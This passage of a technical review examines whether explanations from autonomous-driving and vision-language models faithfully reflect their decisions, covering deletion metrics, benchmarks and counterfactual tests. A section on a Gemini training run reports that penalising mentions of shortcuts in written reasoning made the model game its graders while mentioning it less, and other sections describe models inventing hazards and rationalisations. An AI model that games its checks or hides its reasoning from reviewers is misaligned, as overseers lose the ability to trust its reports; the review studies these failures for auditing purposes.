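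*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adapts the deletion test to detectors by using a score that combines box overlap with confidence. A drop in this score can mean that the detector is less sure of the person or that it has drawn the box in the wrong place. *EIVE* (2026) presents an explainer for transformer-based detectors, tests it partly on street scenes, and reports the two effects separately.

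The area has a basic flaw as a score for comparing detections, because it depends on where the curve starts. Suppose a detector responds to one pedestrian at 0.8 and to another at 0.4, and that both maps rank the pixels equally well. Each deletion then reduces the two responses in the same proportion:

| Pixels removed | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Share of starting response |
|---|---|---|---|
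| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.27 for pedestrian A and 0.135 for pedestrian B. By this measure B's explanation is twice as faithful, although the two maps are equally good.

Dividing each curve by its starting value gives 0.34 for both pedestrians and solves the problem in this example. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of networks that check whether a driver's eyes are open, uses this correction. But the correction works badly for weak detections, because if the response starts at 0.02, a random change of 0.01 is half the signal.

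### An audit across two datasets

Florez-Zela measured how large this effect is in practice. The detector, a small general-purpose model called YOLOv8s, stayed the same throughout. The images came from PIE and JAAD, two collections of video filmed from moving vehicles. From each collection, Florez-Zela selected 300 correctly detected pedestrians, 100 each from the low, middle and high thirds of the detector's confidence scores. The audit therefore left out pedestrians that the detector missed.

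The starting response $f_0$ is the detector's response to the crop before any deletion. It differs from the confidence in the full frame because the detector processes the crop as a new image. The last column below shows the mean area divided by the mean starting response, a rough correction for the strength of that response.

| Dataset | Confidence | Mean area | Mean $f_0$ | Area / $f_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
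| PIE | low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.25 |
| PIE | middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.22 |
| PIE | high | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | low | 0.039 | 0.229 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | middle | 0.063 | 0.434 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | high | 0.161 | 0.742 | 0.22 |

Judged by area, the detector's least certain detections appear to have the most faithful explanations, but largely because of how the measure works. The result therefore gives little reassurance about the uncertain cases, which matter most for safety. The rank correlation between the area and $f_0$ was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD, where 1 would mean that ranking the detections by either quantity would give the same order. In PIE, the raw area more than doubles from low to high confidence, but it rises by only about a tenth after the rough correction.

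To compare the datasets fairly, Florez-Zela sorted the detections into five bins by starting response and compared PIE with JAAD within each bin. In the three bins between 0.2 and 0.8, the area was larger for PIE by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. These gaps were statistically significant and substantial next to the overall mean of 0.112. PIE and JAAD did not differ significantly in the weakest and strongest bins. The gaps in the middle bins remained when Florez-Zela divided each curve by its starting response.

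So the same explainer on the same detector gets a worse faithfulness score in PIE even when the detections are equally strong. The maps themselves may not be worse, because the area under the curve also depends on how well the detector recognises a pedestrian from the remaining pixels. If people in PIE are easier to recognise from a part of the body, their curves will fall more slowly even with a perfect map. Florez-Zela says size, occlusion and lighting may influence the scores and warns against reading the gaps as safety margins. The practical advice to check explanations separately for each setting where the car will drive is sound whatever causes the gaps.

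### Unnatural images

Deletion also creates pictures unlike any in the detector's training data. Blacking out parts of a street scene may lower the detector's response because the picture is strange, rather than because the missing pixels held the evidence. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) showed in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* that this happens with image classifiers. Random deletions that left most of the content visible changed some predictions. With all four networks they tried, the deletion test was poor at distinguishing real saliency maps from random selections of pixels.

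An early remedy was to retrain the network on the damaged images so that they were no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It takes a lot of computation, with five training runs for every explanation method and level of deletion. It also suits an audit poorly, because the retrained network is no longer the one in the car. A later test, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills gaps the same way. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both tests favour blurry maps. D-RISE would probably benefit from this bias, since it builds its maps from enlarged, soft-edged masks.

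Cohen and colleagues proposed filling the gaps with realistic content. An image generator repaints the regions that the map ranks highest so that they depict the classifier's second choice, and the map scores well if the classifier switches to that class. The new test separated real maps from random ones and changed the ranking of methods. SmoothGrad, which produces scattered maps, came first under the older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad came first under the new one. Cohen and colleagues also report that their ranking agrees better with human preferences. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can judge whether a map looks sensible but not whether it accurately reflects how the network reached its output.

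Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, doubt that any of the usual fills is good enough. They compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the fill. The more information a fill removed, the less natural it made the images, and realistic repainting had the same trade-off. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. The researchers propose generating a fill for each network that leaves its last layer of features close to zero, so that the filled area contains nothing the network recognises. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it, and an assessor would need access to the network's internals to generate the fill.

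They also prove that, for a simple linear model, RISE is among the best possible methods when the test sets deleted pixels to zero. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best methods are plain gradients and SmoothGrad. RISE and D-RISE make their maps by darkening parts of the image, so a test that blackens pixels favors them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found areas of 0.091 to 0.130 for RISE, against 0.221 to 0.544 for the faster methods native to each network. Florez-Zela found a similar difference, with a mean area of 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM. Some of that difference must arise because D-RISE explains one particular detection and EigenCAM doesn't. But Florez-Zela set deleted pixels to zero throughout, and using the same fill for both methods does not make the comparison neutral.

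An auditor can at least test whether a map does better than no explanation. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which concerns software for spotting AI-generated pictures, counts a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights changes the score more, by a statistically clear margin, than deleting what the best of three trivial maps highlights. Those maps are random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges of the image. The blob would be hard to beat in the pedestrian audit, where the person usually fills the middle ninth of the crop, because blacking out the centre would quickly remove the pedestrian without any knowledge of the detector. Florez-Zela compared D-RISE only with EigenCAM, so D-RISE's low areas may be due in good part to its highlighting the middle of the picture.

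## How explanations become rationalisations

D-RISE at least computes its maps from the detector's own responses, whereas text explainers such as BEEF are trained on reasons given by people. They learn which reasons usually accompany which actions, so they can produce a convincing reason for an action without any information about what caused it.

### Learning the usual reason

Let $x_i$ be the images in training clip $i$, $a_i$ the car's action and $r_i$ the reason an annotator wrote for it. Developers adjust the explainer's weights $\phi$ to reduce

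$$L(\phi) = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, a_i),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the probability the explainer assigns to the annotator's reason. The loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often people give each reason for that kind of scene and action. The driving network does not appear in the formula. Even a side branch learns to use the network's internal state only where it helps to predict what a person would have written.

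Some developers now generate the reasons automatically. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a procedure that works out from a logged drive what the car did from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. A small set of VLMs then receives the scene and the action and supplies reasons, and the procedure keeps the one that fits both best. If the log showed the car braking with no visible cause, the VLMs would probably still supply a reason, and the next model would learn from it.

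A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model can rationalise even if it writes its reasoning before the trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) both report that altering the written reasoning hardly changed the car's planned path.

### A phantom-braking case

Phantom braking is braking for an obstacle that isn't there. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h on a dry motorway, with a lorry 120 metres ahead at the same speed. The perception system mistakes a bridge's shadow for a stationary vehicle 50 metres away, and the planner brakes hard. An outside narrator receives the video and a record of the braking, and has to explain why the car braked.

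Suppose also that the narrator's training data contained 1,000 clips of human drivers braking on a motorway behind another vehicle. Annotators attributed the braking to the vehicle ahead slowing in 850 clips, to someone merging in 100, and to something else in 50. None mentioned a shadow mistaken for a car, because people rarely brake for that reason. The video shows the lorry keeping its speed, but clips of hard braking behind a steady vehicle are so rare that the narrator has learned little about how to describe them. It generates the most common explanation: "The car is braking because the lorry ahead is slowing down."

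This narrator would be right about 85% of the time on recordings of human drivers, so it would do well in a test based on them. But it would be wrong about every case of phantom braking, the fault the auditor is looking for.

The narrator describes the lorry as slowing down, but it isn't. An auditor can catch this error by comparing the sentence with the video. If the developer trains the narrator to describe only what is visible, it may write "The car is braking because there is a lorry ahead". Everything in that sentence is in the picture, but the lorry played no part in the braking. To discover that, someone has to remove the lorry from the images and run the driving system again.

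Even if the narrator no longer cited the lorry, it could still omit the shadow that caused the braking, as in the true statement "The car is braking on a clear motorway." Omission is the hardest of the faults to detect from the text because nothing in the sentence points to what is missing. The auditor would have to find the false vehicle in the perception system's object list. If an end-to-end model has no such list, the auditor would have to search the image for regions that change the braking.

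Most published tests cover only the first fault, because researchers can check a sentence against an image without access to a driving system. These tests still show a lot about where explanations come from.

### Answers without a picture

If an explainer takes its reasons from the scene, hiding the scene should ruin its answers. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They put 20,498 questions to 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clear images, 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and failed cameras, and completely black images. Of these questions, 1,261 are basic questions about 200 moments of driving, and the rest are versions for damaged images. The questions cover what an object is doing, what it will do next, what the car should do and how the car is moving.

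GPT-4o, the strongest commercial model in the test, scored 75.75 out of 100 on planning questions with clear images, 75.36 with damaged images and 73.21 with black ones. Across all the open-ended questions, it kept about 95% of its score when the images were black. Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, some of which it may have been able to guess, so the 95% could be a little high.

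The models did not all behave alike. On multiple-choice questions about what an object was doing, where guessing would be right about a third of the time, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
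| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The models in the last two rows scored worse than guessing, possibly because they often declined to choose. If so, they behaved better than GPT-4o but lost points for it, because the benchmark compares every answer with the correct one for the original image.

The questions helped the models guess. Each question identifies an object by its camera and its position in the picture, and a vehicle in the middle of the front camera's view is usually going straight ahead. When the images were damaged, people's accuracy fell clearly, while most of the VLMs' scores barely changed.

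Models can also detect that an image is damaged and still answer as if it were clear. When Xie and colleagues asked directly about the weather in the image, LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly identified the type of bad weather in 69.7% of cases. Several models became less accurate when a driving question mentioned the damage, and some responded that the answer couldn't be determined from such an image. Without that mention, the models rarely raised the problem. An auditor who uses a VLM as a narrator would benefit from asking about image quality first.

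### How skewed answers and lenient graders hid the problem

Earlier tests had missed much of this because most driving is uneventful. DriveBench takes its questions from DriveLM, an older dataset in which about 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going straight". A model that always gave that answer would score above 70%, and training on the same data would encourage it to do so. After Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, the models they list scored between 23.0% and 36.5% on these four-option questions with clear images, so several did no better than chance.

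Open-ended answers are harder to mark. A DriveLM model that Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned on the dataset scored far higher than the others on word overlap with the reference answers, but lower than GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when a language model marked the answers. Fine-tuning had taught it the dataset's answer template more than how to interpret the scene.

Language-model graders can assess more than phrasing, but DriveBench's grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, received only text, not the images. In one example, it gave an answer 86 points when it had the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when a description of the object was added. A grader with little information about the scene has to score an answer mostly on how reasonable it sounds, so a rationalisation can score well.

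The marking scheme can make this worse. In another example, Xie and colleagues asked models to identify the important objects in images where simulated water on the lens hid most of the street. Several models listed traffic lights and pedestrians that were not visible. Qwen2-VL mentioned pedestrians who might cross the road and received 60 points, 25 of them for clarity and grammar. The reference answer included a red light and a cyclist, so a guess about a typical street could also earn credit for content.

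### Newer models

Two studies from November 2026 repeated the idea with newer open models and better controls. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) counted declining to answer as a correct response in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. In their benchmark, DriveAnswer, models receive each question twice, once with enough evidence and once without something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. The images stay sharp, and the car is often still visible.

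Five models still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions when the necessary evidence was missing. Gemma-4-12B did best, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it on only 44% of questions. The most striking result was on motion questions, where Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time with the evidence but gave the correct pair of responses only 1% of the time. The 83% alone would have suggested that it was reading the motion from the frames.

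Nguyen and colleagues largely stopped two of the models from answering without evidence by training them on pairs of the same kind, with "abstain" as the target whenever evidence was missing. The share of unanswerable questions that Gemma answered anyway fell from 30.4% to 0.4%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 50.7% to 1.7%. Both models also became more accurate when the evidence was there. But the training and test questions all came from one driving dataset and withheld evidence in the same ways, so the models might still guess when something else is missing.

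In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small VLMs yes-or-no questions about bad weather and junctions. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the weather questions. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no. SmolVLM was right 85.8% of the time when the answer was no but only 43.8% of the time when it was yes, so a large part of its score came from a tendency to answer no.

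The researchers also added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and found that the models changed their answers in 13% to 39% of cases. That range is hard to interpret because some answers, such as whether there is a vehicle ahead, should stay the same in any weather.

Their analysis of the models' written reasons is more useful here. They took questions that models had got wrong and asked for a decision and the visual evidence for it. Correct explanations referred to things in the picture, while wrong ones mostly consisted of general safety advice and invented hazards, such as a wet road or a blocked view. Models also often gave confident recommendations when they had no image. The invented details would justify caution, as one would expect from a model that has learned what people write about careful driving.

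Neither study included the largest current models, which may guess less often. But even a narrator that always declined to answer when it lacked evidence would solve only part of the problem. In the phantom-braking case, the lorry is clearly visible, so this rule would not stop the narrator from naming it as the cause.

### Better verdicts without better reasons

A developer might hope that explanations improve by themselves as a model gets better at its main task. The best evidence on this comes from a different field. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied models that classify images with text, mostly memes, as harmful or harmless and write a rationale for each verdict. They broke each rationale into small factual statements about the image and had a verifier check them one by one. If a rationale contains $n$ such statements and $s_k$ is 1 when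 the image supports statement $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the rationale's score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k.$$

Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a rationale and a verdict gave 66.4% accuracy on one dataset, and the image supported 73.3% of the statements in its rationales. Thyme, a method that lets the model crop and inspect parts of the image, raised accuracy to 78.9% but lowered support to 71.4%. With a larger model on another dataset, a similar method called DeepEyes raised accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8% and lowered support from 80.6% to 74.1%. There were exceptions, such as a third dataset on which Thyme improved both. When models were asked only for a rationale and a verdict, support was slightly lower for the 32-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one on all four datasets.

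Wang and colleagues then checked the reasons given for the verdict in the rationales whose visual facts were all correct. Some correctly labelled a meme as harmful but named the wrong target, much as a driving explanation might describe a real lorry but wrongly blame it. The comparison is loose because the study judged the reasons against what human annotators considered harmful about the meme. It doesn't address whether that had influenced the model's verdict.

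The models made most of their errors on attributes and relations and were more reliable about which objects were present. If driving explainers share this weakness, "there is a lorry" will usually be right, but "the lorry is braking" or "the lorry is in our lane" will be wrong more often. An explanation needs these details to give a reason for the car's action as well as describe the scene.

Training that targets grounding can improve it. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for using its image tools only when the resulting rationale was better supported than one written without them. The model's rationales were about 20% better supported than those of strong baselines, and its accuracy was similar.

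### Training explanations to look good

Rewarding an explanation for how it reads can have the opposite effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. The model was a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the case involves neither a car nor a separate explainer. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming the test that marks a solution, also applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

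According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The run was small and did not feed into any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

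A post hoc explainer could be more prone to this effect. Google's penalty could have discouraged the shortcuts themselves, because the same model produced both the reasoning and the solutions. If a developer freezes the driving network and rewards the explainer for sentences that raters like, training can change the wording but can't improve the driving.

Suppose a car brakes 1,000 times during a test, and 20 of these are phantom braking. An explainer writes "no clear cause visible" for 12 of the 20 and for 49 of the 980 ordinary cases. An auditor who reviews those 61 clips will find phantom braking in about one in five, compared with one in 50 if she picked clips at random. Raters give "no clear cause visible" low marks because they find it unhelpful, so the developer trains the explainer to name a cause every time. The new explanations read better and may be right for most of the ordinary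 cases, but the auditor can no longer use "no clear cause visible" to find the 12 faults.

The same thing could happen if a developer used a grader like DriveBench's as the reward, since it awards points for confidence, clarity and logical justification. Explanations can become misleading in these ways without anyone intending it, although people can also make them misleading on purpose.

### The narrator as a second observer

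A model that can't explain the driving system may still describe the road well, and a second description is useful in itself. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed to provide one. One branch processes several low-resolution frames to track the scene over time, and another processes the latest frame in high resolution to capture details that might otherwise be lost, such as a distant pedestrian. The model then describes the main risk in words and draws a box around the object responsible. Gao and colleagues report that it beat comparable models at both tasks and was notably better at locating small objects.

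The box makes the description easy to check. If the text mentions a pedestrian behind a parked van and the box contains a litter bin, a reviewer can see the mistake. An auditor can also compare the objects the narrator reports with the perception system's list. In the phantom-braking case, the narrator might report a lorry far ahead and an otherwise empty lane, while the list contains a stationary vehicle at 50 metres. The disagreement would lead her to the shadow, even though the narrator has no information about why the car braked.

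When auditing perception, it is better not to tell the language model that writes the explanation what the car did. If the prompt says that the car braked, the model will most likely give a reason for braking, and it may describe a harmless lorry as a hazard. An auditor can ask for a description of the scene first, then compare it with the car's action.

A second observer adds less if it fails in the same places as the first. Suppose the perception system misses one pedestrian in 100 and the narrator misses one in ten. If their errors are unrelated, the narrator will detect nine out of ten of the people the perception system missed. If both tend to miss people in dark clothing at night, it may detect far fewer, and DriveBench suggests that a VLM with a poor view will often describe a typical street instead. Using a different camera or a model with different training data would help. The auditor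 can also measure the overlap by running the narrator on recordings in which the perception system is known to have missed someone.

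## Testing whether a stated reason affected the decision

In the phantom-braking case, the narrator attributed the braking to a lorry, although the car had braked for a shadow. An auditor who suspects such a mistake can change either the written reason or the scene and see whether the car's action changes.

Editing an explanation can test whether a stated reason affected the decision only if the machine computes its action from that text. Editing a post hoc explainer's sentences cannot change the trajectory, so this test doesn't work there. If the explanation cites a lorry, an auditor has to remove the lorry from the sensor data and run the driving system again to learn whether it affected the decision.

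### Removing the cited object

Let $f$ be the driving system, $x$ the sensor data and $x^{-c}$ the same data without the cited object $c$. Let $D$ measure how far apart two outputs are, for example in metres between planned positions. Editing an image always disturbs it a little, so the auditor also removes $K$ objects $u_1, \dots, u_K$ that the explanation does not mention, one at a time, and subtracts their average effect:

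$$\Delta_c = D\big(f(x), f(x^{-c})\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D\big(f(x), f(x^{-u_k})\big).$$

Suppose the planner brakes so hard that the car would travel 65 metres in the next three seconds, instead of the 92 metres it would cover at a steady 110 km/h. The auditor gets these results:

| Removed from the images | Planned distance after 3 s | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0 m | |
| Lorry (cited) | 66.2 m | 1.2 m |
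| Road sign (control) | 66.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Roadside bush (control) | 64.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Bridge's shadow | 91.8 m | 26.8 m |

The controls changed the distance by 0.9 metres on average, so the lorry's effect is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 metres and the explanation is wrong. The shadow's effect is 25.9 metres. The method resembles the deletion test for heat maps, except that the auditor removes a whole object named in a sentence. If the car has lidar and radar, she must also remove the object from those data and from any earlier frames the system still uses.

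A stated reason can be true even if removing it alone has little effect on the decision. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. The car will keep waiting if the auditor removes only the pedestrian, because the light is still red, or changes only the light, because the pedestrian is still there. The auditor has to make both changes at once. If the car sets off only then, either cause was enough to keep it waiting, and an explanation that cites one of them is incomplete rather than false.

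It also matters which model the auditor reruns. If she gives the edited images only to the model that writes the explanations, and it no longer mentions a lorry, she has learned that this model uses the images. A changed explanation can be a useful warning sign, but it is not evidence about the driving system. Most published tests don't show this distinction because they use a single model that both decides and explains.

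The test starts from the stated reason, so it can rule out the lorry without identifying the shadow. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision instead. For a planner that reads a written description of motorway traffic, it searches for a small change to the description, such as a different speed for a nearby car, that turns a safe decision into a dangerous one. Depending on the planner's language model, 34% to 69% of the searches changed the decision while keeping the description naturally worded and close to the original. The method needs access to the planner's internals, and a planner that works from images would need a different kind of search.

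### Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated an input-side test for VLMs that answer questions about pictures. The procedure, EDCT, has four steps:

1. The VLM answers a question about an image, then gives its reason in five or six sentences.
2. A language model picks out the visual features that the reason relies on, such as the yellow colour of a traffic light.
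3. An image editor changes one of these features, for example from yellow to green, and leaves the rest of the picture alone as far as it can.
4. The VLM answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer. A language model acting as judge checks both against the edit.

The judge gives the new answer a score $a_i$ of 1 if it fits edit $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and scores the new explanation $e_i$ in the same way. The overall score for $k$ edits is

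$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, e_i,$$

so an edit counts as a success only if both fit.

On 120 examples from OK-VQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 0.67 and Llama 3.2 Vision scored lowest with 0.44. These scores depend heavily on which language model picks out the features and judges the results. When Ding and colleagues switched to a different one, Gemini's score fell to 0.56, a drop about as large as its lead over the second-placed model. The judge also relied on the editing instruction, so a correct answer could count as a mistake if the editor failed to carry out that instruction.

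*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version that corrects some of these problems. It ran 300 tests, 80 of them on driving images, and discarded edits that failed an automatic check. The check is lenient, since it accepts an edit that alters more than 10% of the target area and less than 30% of everything else, but two human annotators agreed with its verdicts in 90% and 95% of cases. The annotators also scored the VLM's responses, and the automatic score matched theirs in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed with each other.

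The new version also allows an answer to stay the same when other evidence supports it. A model that recognised a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen may still call it a car when the headlights are missing, as long as it no longer mentions headlights. Even with this allowance, the six models scored only between 0.44 and 0.60 overall, and between 0.47 and 0.65 on the driving images. The explanations were suitable less often than the answers. After the first edit, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave a suitable answer in 62% of cases and a suitable explanation in 46%.

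Some of these failures may come from the model misreading images rather than from unfaithful explanations. In a side experiment with 48 driving images, Qwen3-VL-8B counted a vehicle's axles correctly in 69% of the originals and 34.5% of the edited versions. A model that misreads an edited image fails EDCT even if its first explanation was accurate. A pass is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since Ding and colleagues treat it only as a failure to find an inconsistency. EDCT also lacks control edits to features that the explanation did not cite. An auditor whose explainer is separate from the driving system would need to add these control edits and replace the VLM's answer with the driving system's output.

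Withholding whole inputs avoids the need to edit images. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) includes a small test with 55 driving questions and six cameras, with the cameras split into two groups of three. Ten VLMs answered from one group and predicted the answer they would give with all six cameras. Adding the missing cameras changed 28.7% of the answers in the median case, but the models rarely predicted a change. The median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% in this task and in each of three others. An explainer's claim that the front camera was sufficient therefore needs checking, which an auditor can do by rerunning the driving system without the other cameras.

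### Editing the reasoning of four driving models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a study from KAIST in South Korea, tests four driving VLAs (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5) by editing text and images. All four write their reasoning before they plan, and the reasoning reaches the planning step in some form, so editing the text is a meaningful test of whether it affects the plan.

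The researchers kept the images fixed, edited a model's reasoning, and had the model plan again. Three of the edits changed the meaning. In one, a language model wrote in a different decision, such as nudging left instead of right. In another, a fixed template contradicted the original decision. In the third, the researchers inserted a decision from another scene. They also tried replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, and deleting it.

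A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also had it plan from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For an edit $T$, they calculated

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}}),$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory from the model's own reasoning, $a_T$ the one from the edited text and $a_{\text{para}}$ the one from the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between corresponding positions on two trajectories. To put the results on a scale, the researchers blanked all the camera images, which moved the trajectories by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement, with the results for AutoVLA and ORION from DriveLM and those for the Alpamayo models from 349 driving events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

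| Edit to the reasoning | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different decision, written by a language model | 19.5% | 14.9% | 8.3% | −0.7% |
| Decision contradicted by a template | 18.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Decision from another scene | 14.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Meaningless filler | 3.0% | 0.8% | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| No text | 0.2% | 6.8% | 19.0% | 7.4% |

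Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was removed than when it gave a different decision. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on the second dataset. For ORION, the language model's new decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

The figure of 19.5% may understate the text's influence on Alpamayo-1.5, because blanking every camera is a drastic comparison. The same edit moved the end of the trajectory by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, and a car 2.1 metres further to one side would be well out of position in its lane. But these distances do not show whether the trajectory moved towards the action in the new text, so even a large one does not prove that the model did what the text described.

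In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines. They compared its decisions with and without human considerations such as safety in the prompt, and varied circumstances such as how soon the car would meet oncoming traffic. The added considerations moved the decisions towards what experts recommended, although the model was more sensitive to some circumstances than to others. The experiment shows that reasons in a prompt can affect a VLM's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the reasons a VLM gives afterwards are the ones that affected its decision.

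### When the text and the trajectory disagree

In the KAIST study, researchers edited images to remove the object named as relevant in a model's reasoning. They used a tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left traces, such as the glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights. They prepared edits for 157 objects from the reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, 164 from Alpamayo-R1 and 104 from AutoVLA.

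After the edits, the models' new reasoning no longer treated the removed objects as present, but the trajectory did not always match that reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first cited a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its trajectory stayed about the same. An auditor who read only the two texts would have concluded that the truck had determined the car's path. The experiment removed only cited objects, so it does not show how much the trajectories would have changed after an irrelevant edit.

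They also ran a simpler check on unedited scenes. In every one where the reasoning mentioned moving left or right, they looked at which side the planned trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, no better than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the Alpamayo models. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions. Alpamayo's reasoning often concerns small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right may still end up to the right of where it started. Measuring movement relative to the lane would settle this.

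AutoVLA's text describes its direction correctly in 93% of these scenes, but putting a different decision in the text has little effect on the trajectory. Both results make sense if the text and the trajectory have a common cause. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, for example, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. A post hoc explainer's text can never cause the action, but it can still be accurate, and an auditor can check its statements about the action against the trajectory.

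According to the KAIST researchers, Song and colleagues had already trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images, and background information supplied as text. Planning stayed good without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background information. Song's team therefore suggested that written reasoning is largely separate from planning, a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator", and called this the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. The KAIST researchers object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model uses its own text. Their edits support the hypothesis for ORION, and mostly for AutoVLA, but less so for Alpamayo-1.5.

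Song's result about images is a reason for caution with input-side tests. If a system plans mainly from its speed and route, removing any object from the images will have almost no effect, and every explanation that cites an object will fail the test. Blanking the cameras first shows whether the system uses them at all, as all four models in the KAIST study did.

### Relevant objects and distractions

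An explainer must also identify which objects could plausibly affect the decision. *CausalDriveBench* tests this with 7,285 questions about real street scenes, where the visible objects fall into three groups. A green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian standing near the crossing is dormant, because they would affect the car if they stepped into the road. A van parked out of the way is a distractor.

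The best of 13 models, the general-purpose VLM Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model with the same language backbone, scored 36.9%. The benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, which can push a score below chance. However, the driving models also tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes, while the general-purpose VLMs tended to dismiss objects that did matter. A narrator with the driving models' tendency would readily cite the lorry in the phantom-braking case, so a developer should not assume that training on driving makes a VLM a better narrator.

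Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was only weakly correlated with error in the planned trajectory (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate trajectories but ranked seventh on the questions. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and comparing models does not show whether language and planning are linked within any one of them. The questions are also about what matters in the scene, so a model could answer them all correctly while its own driving depended on something else.

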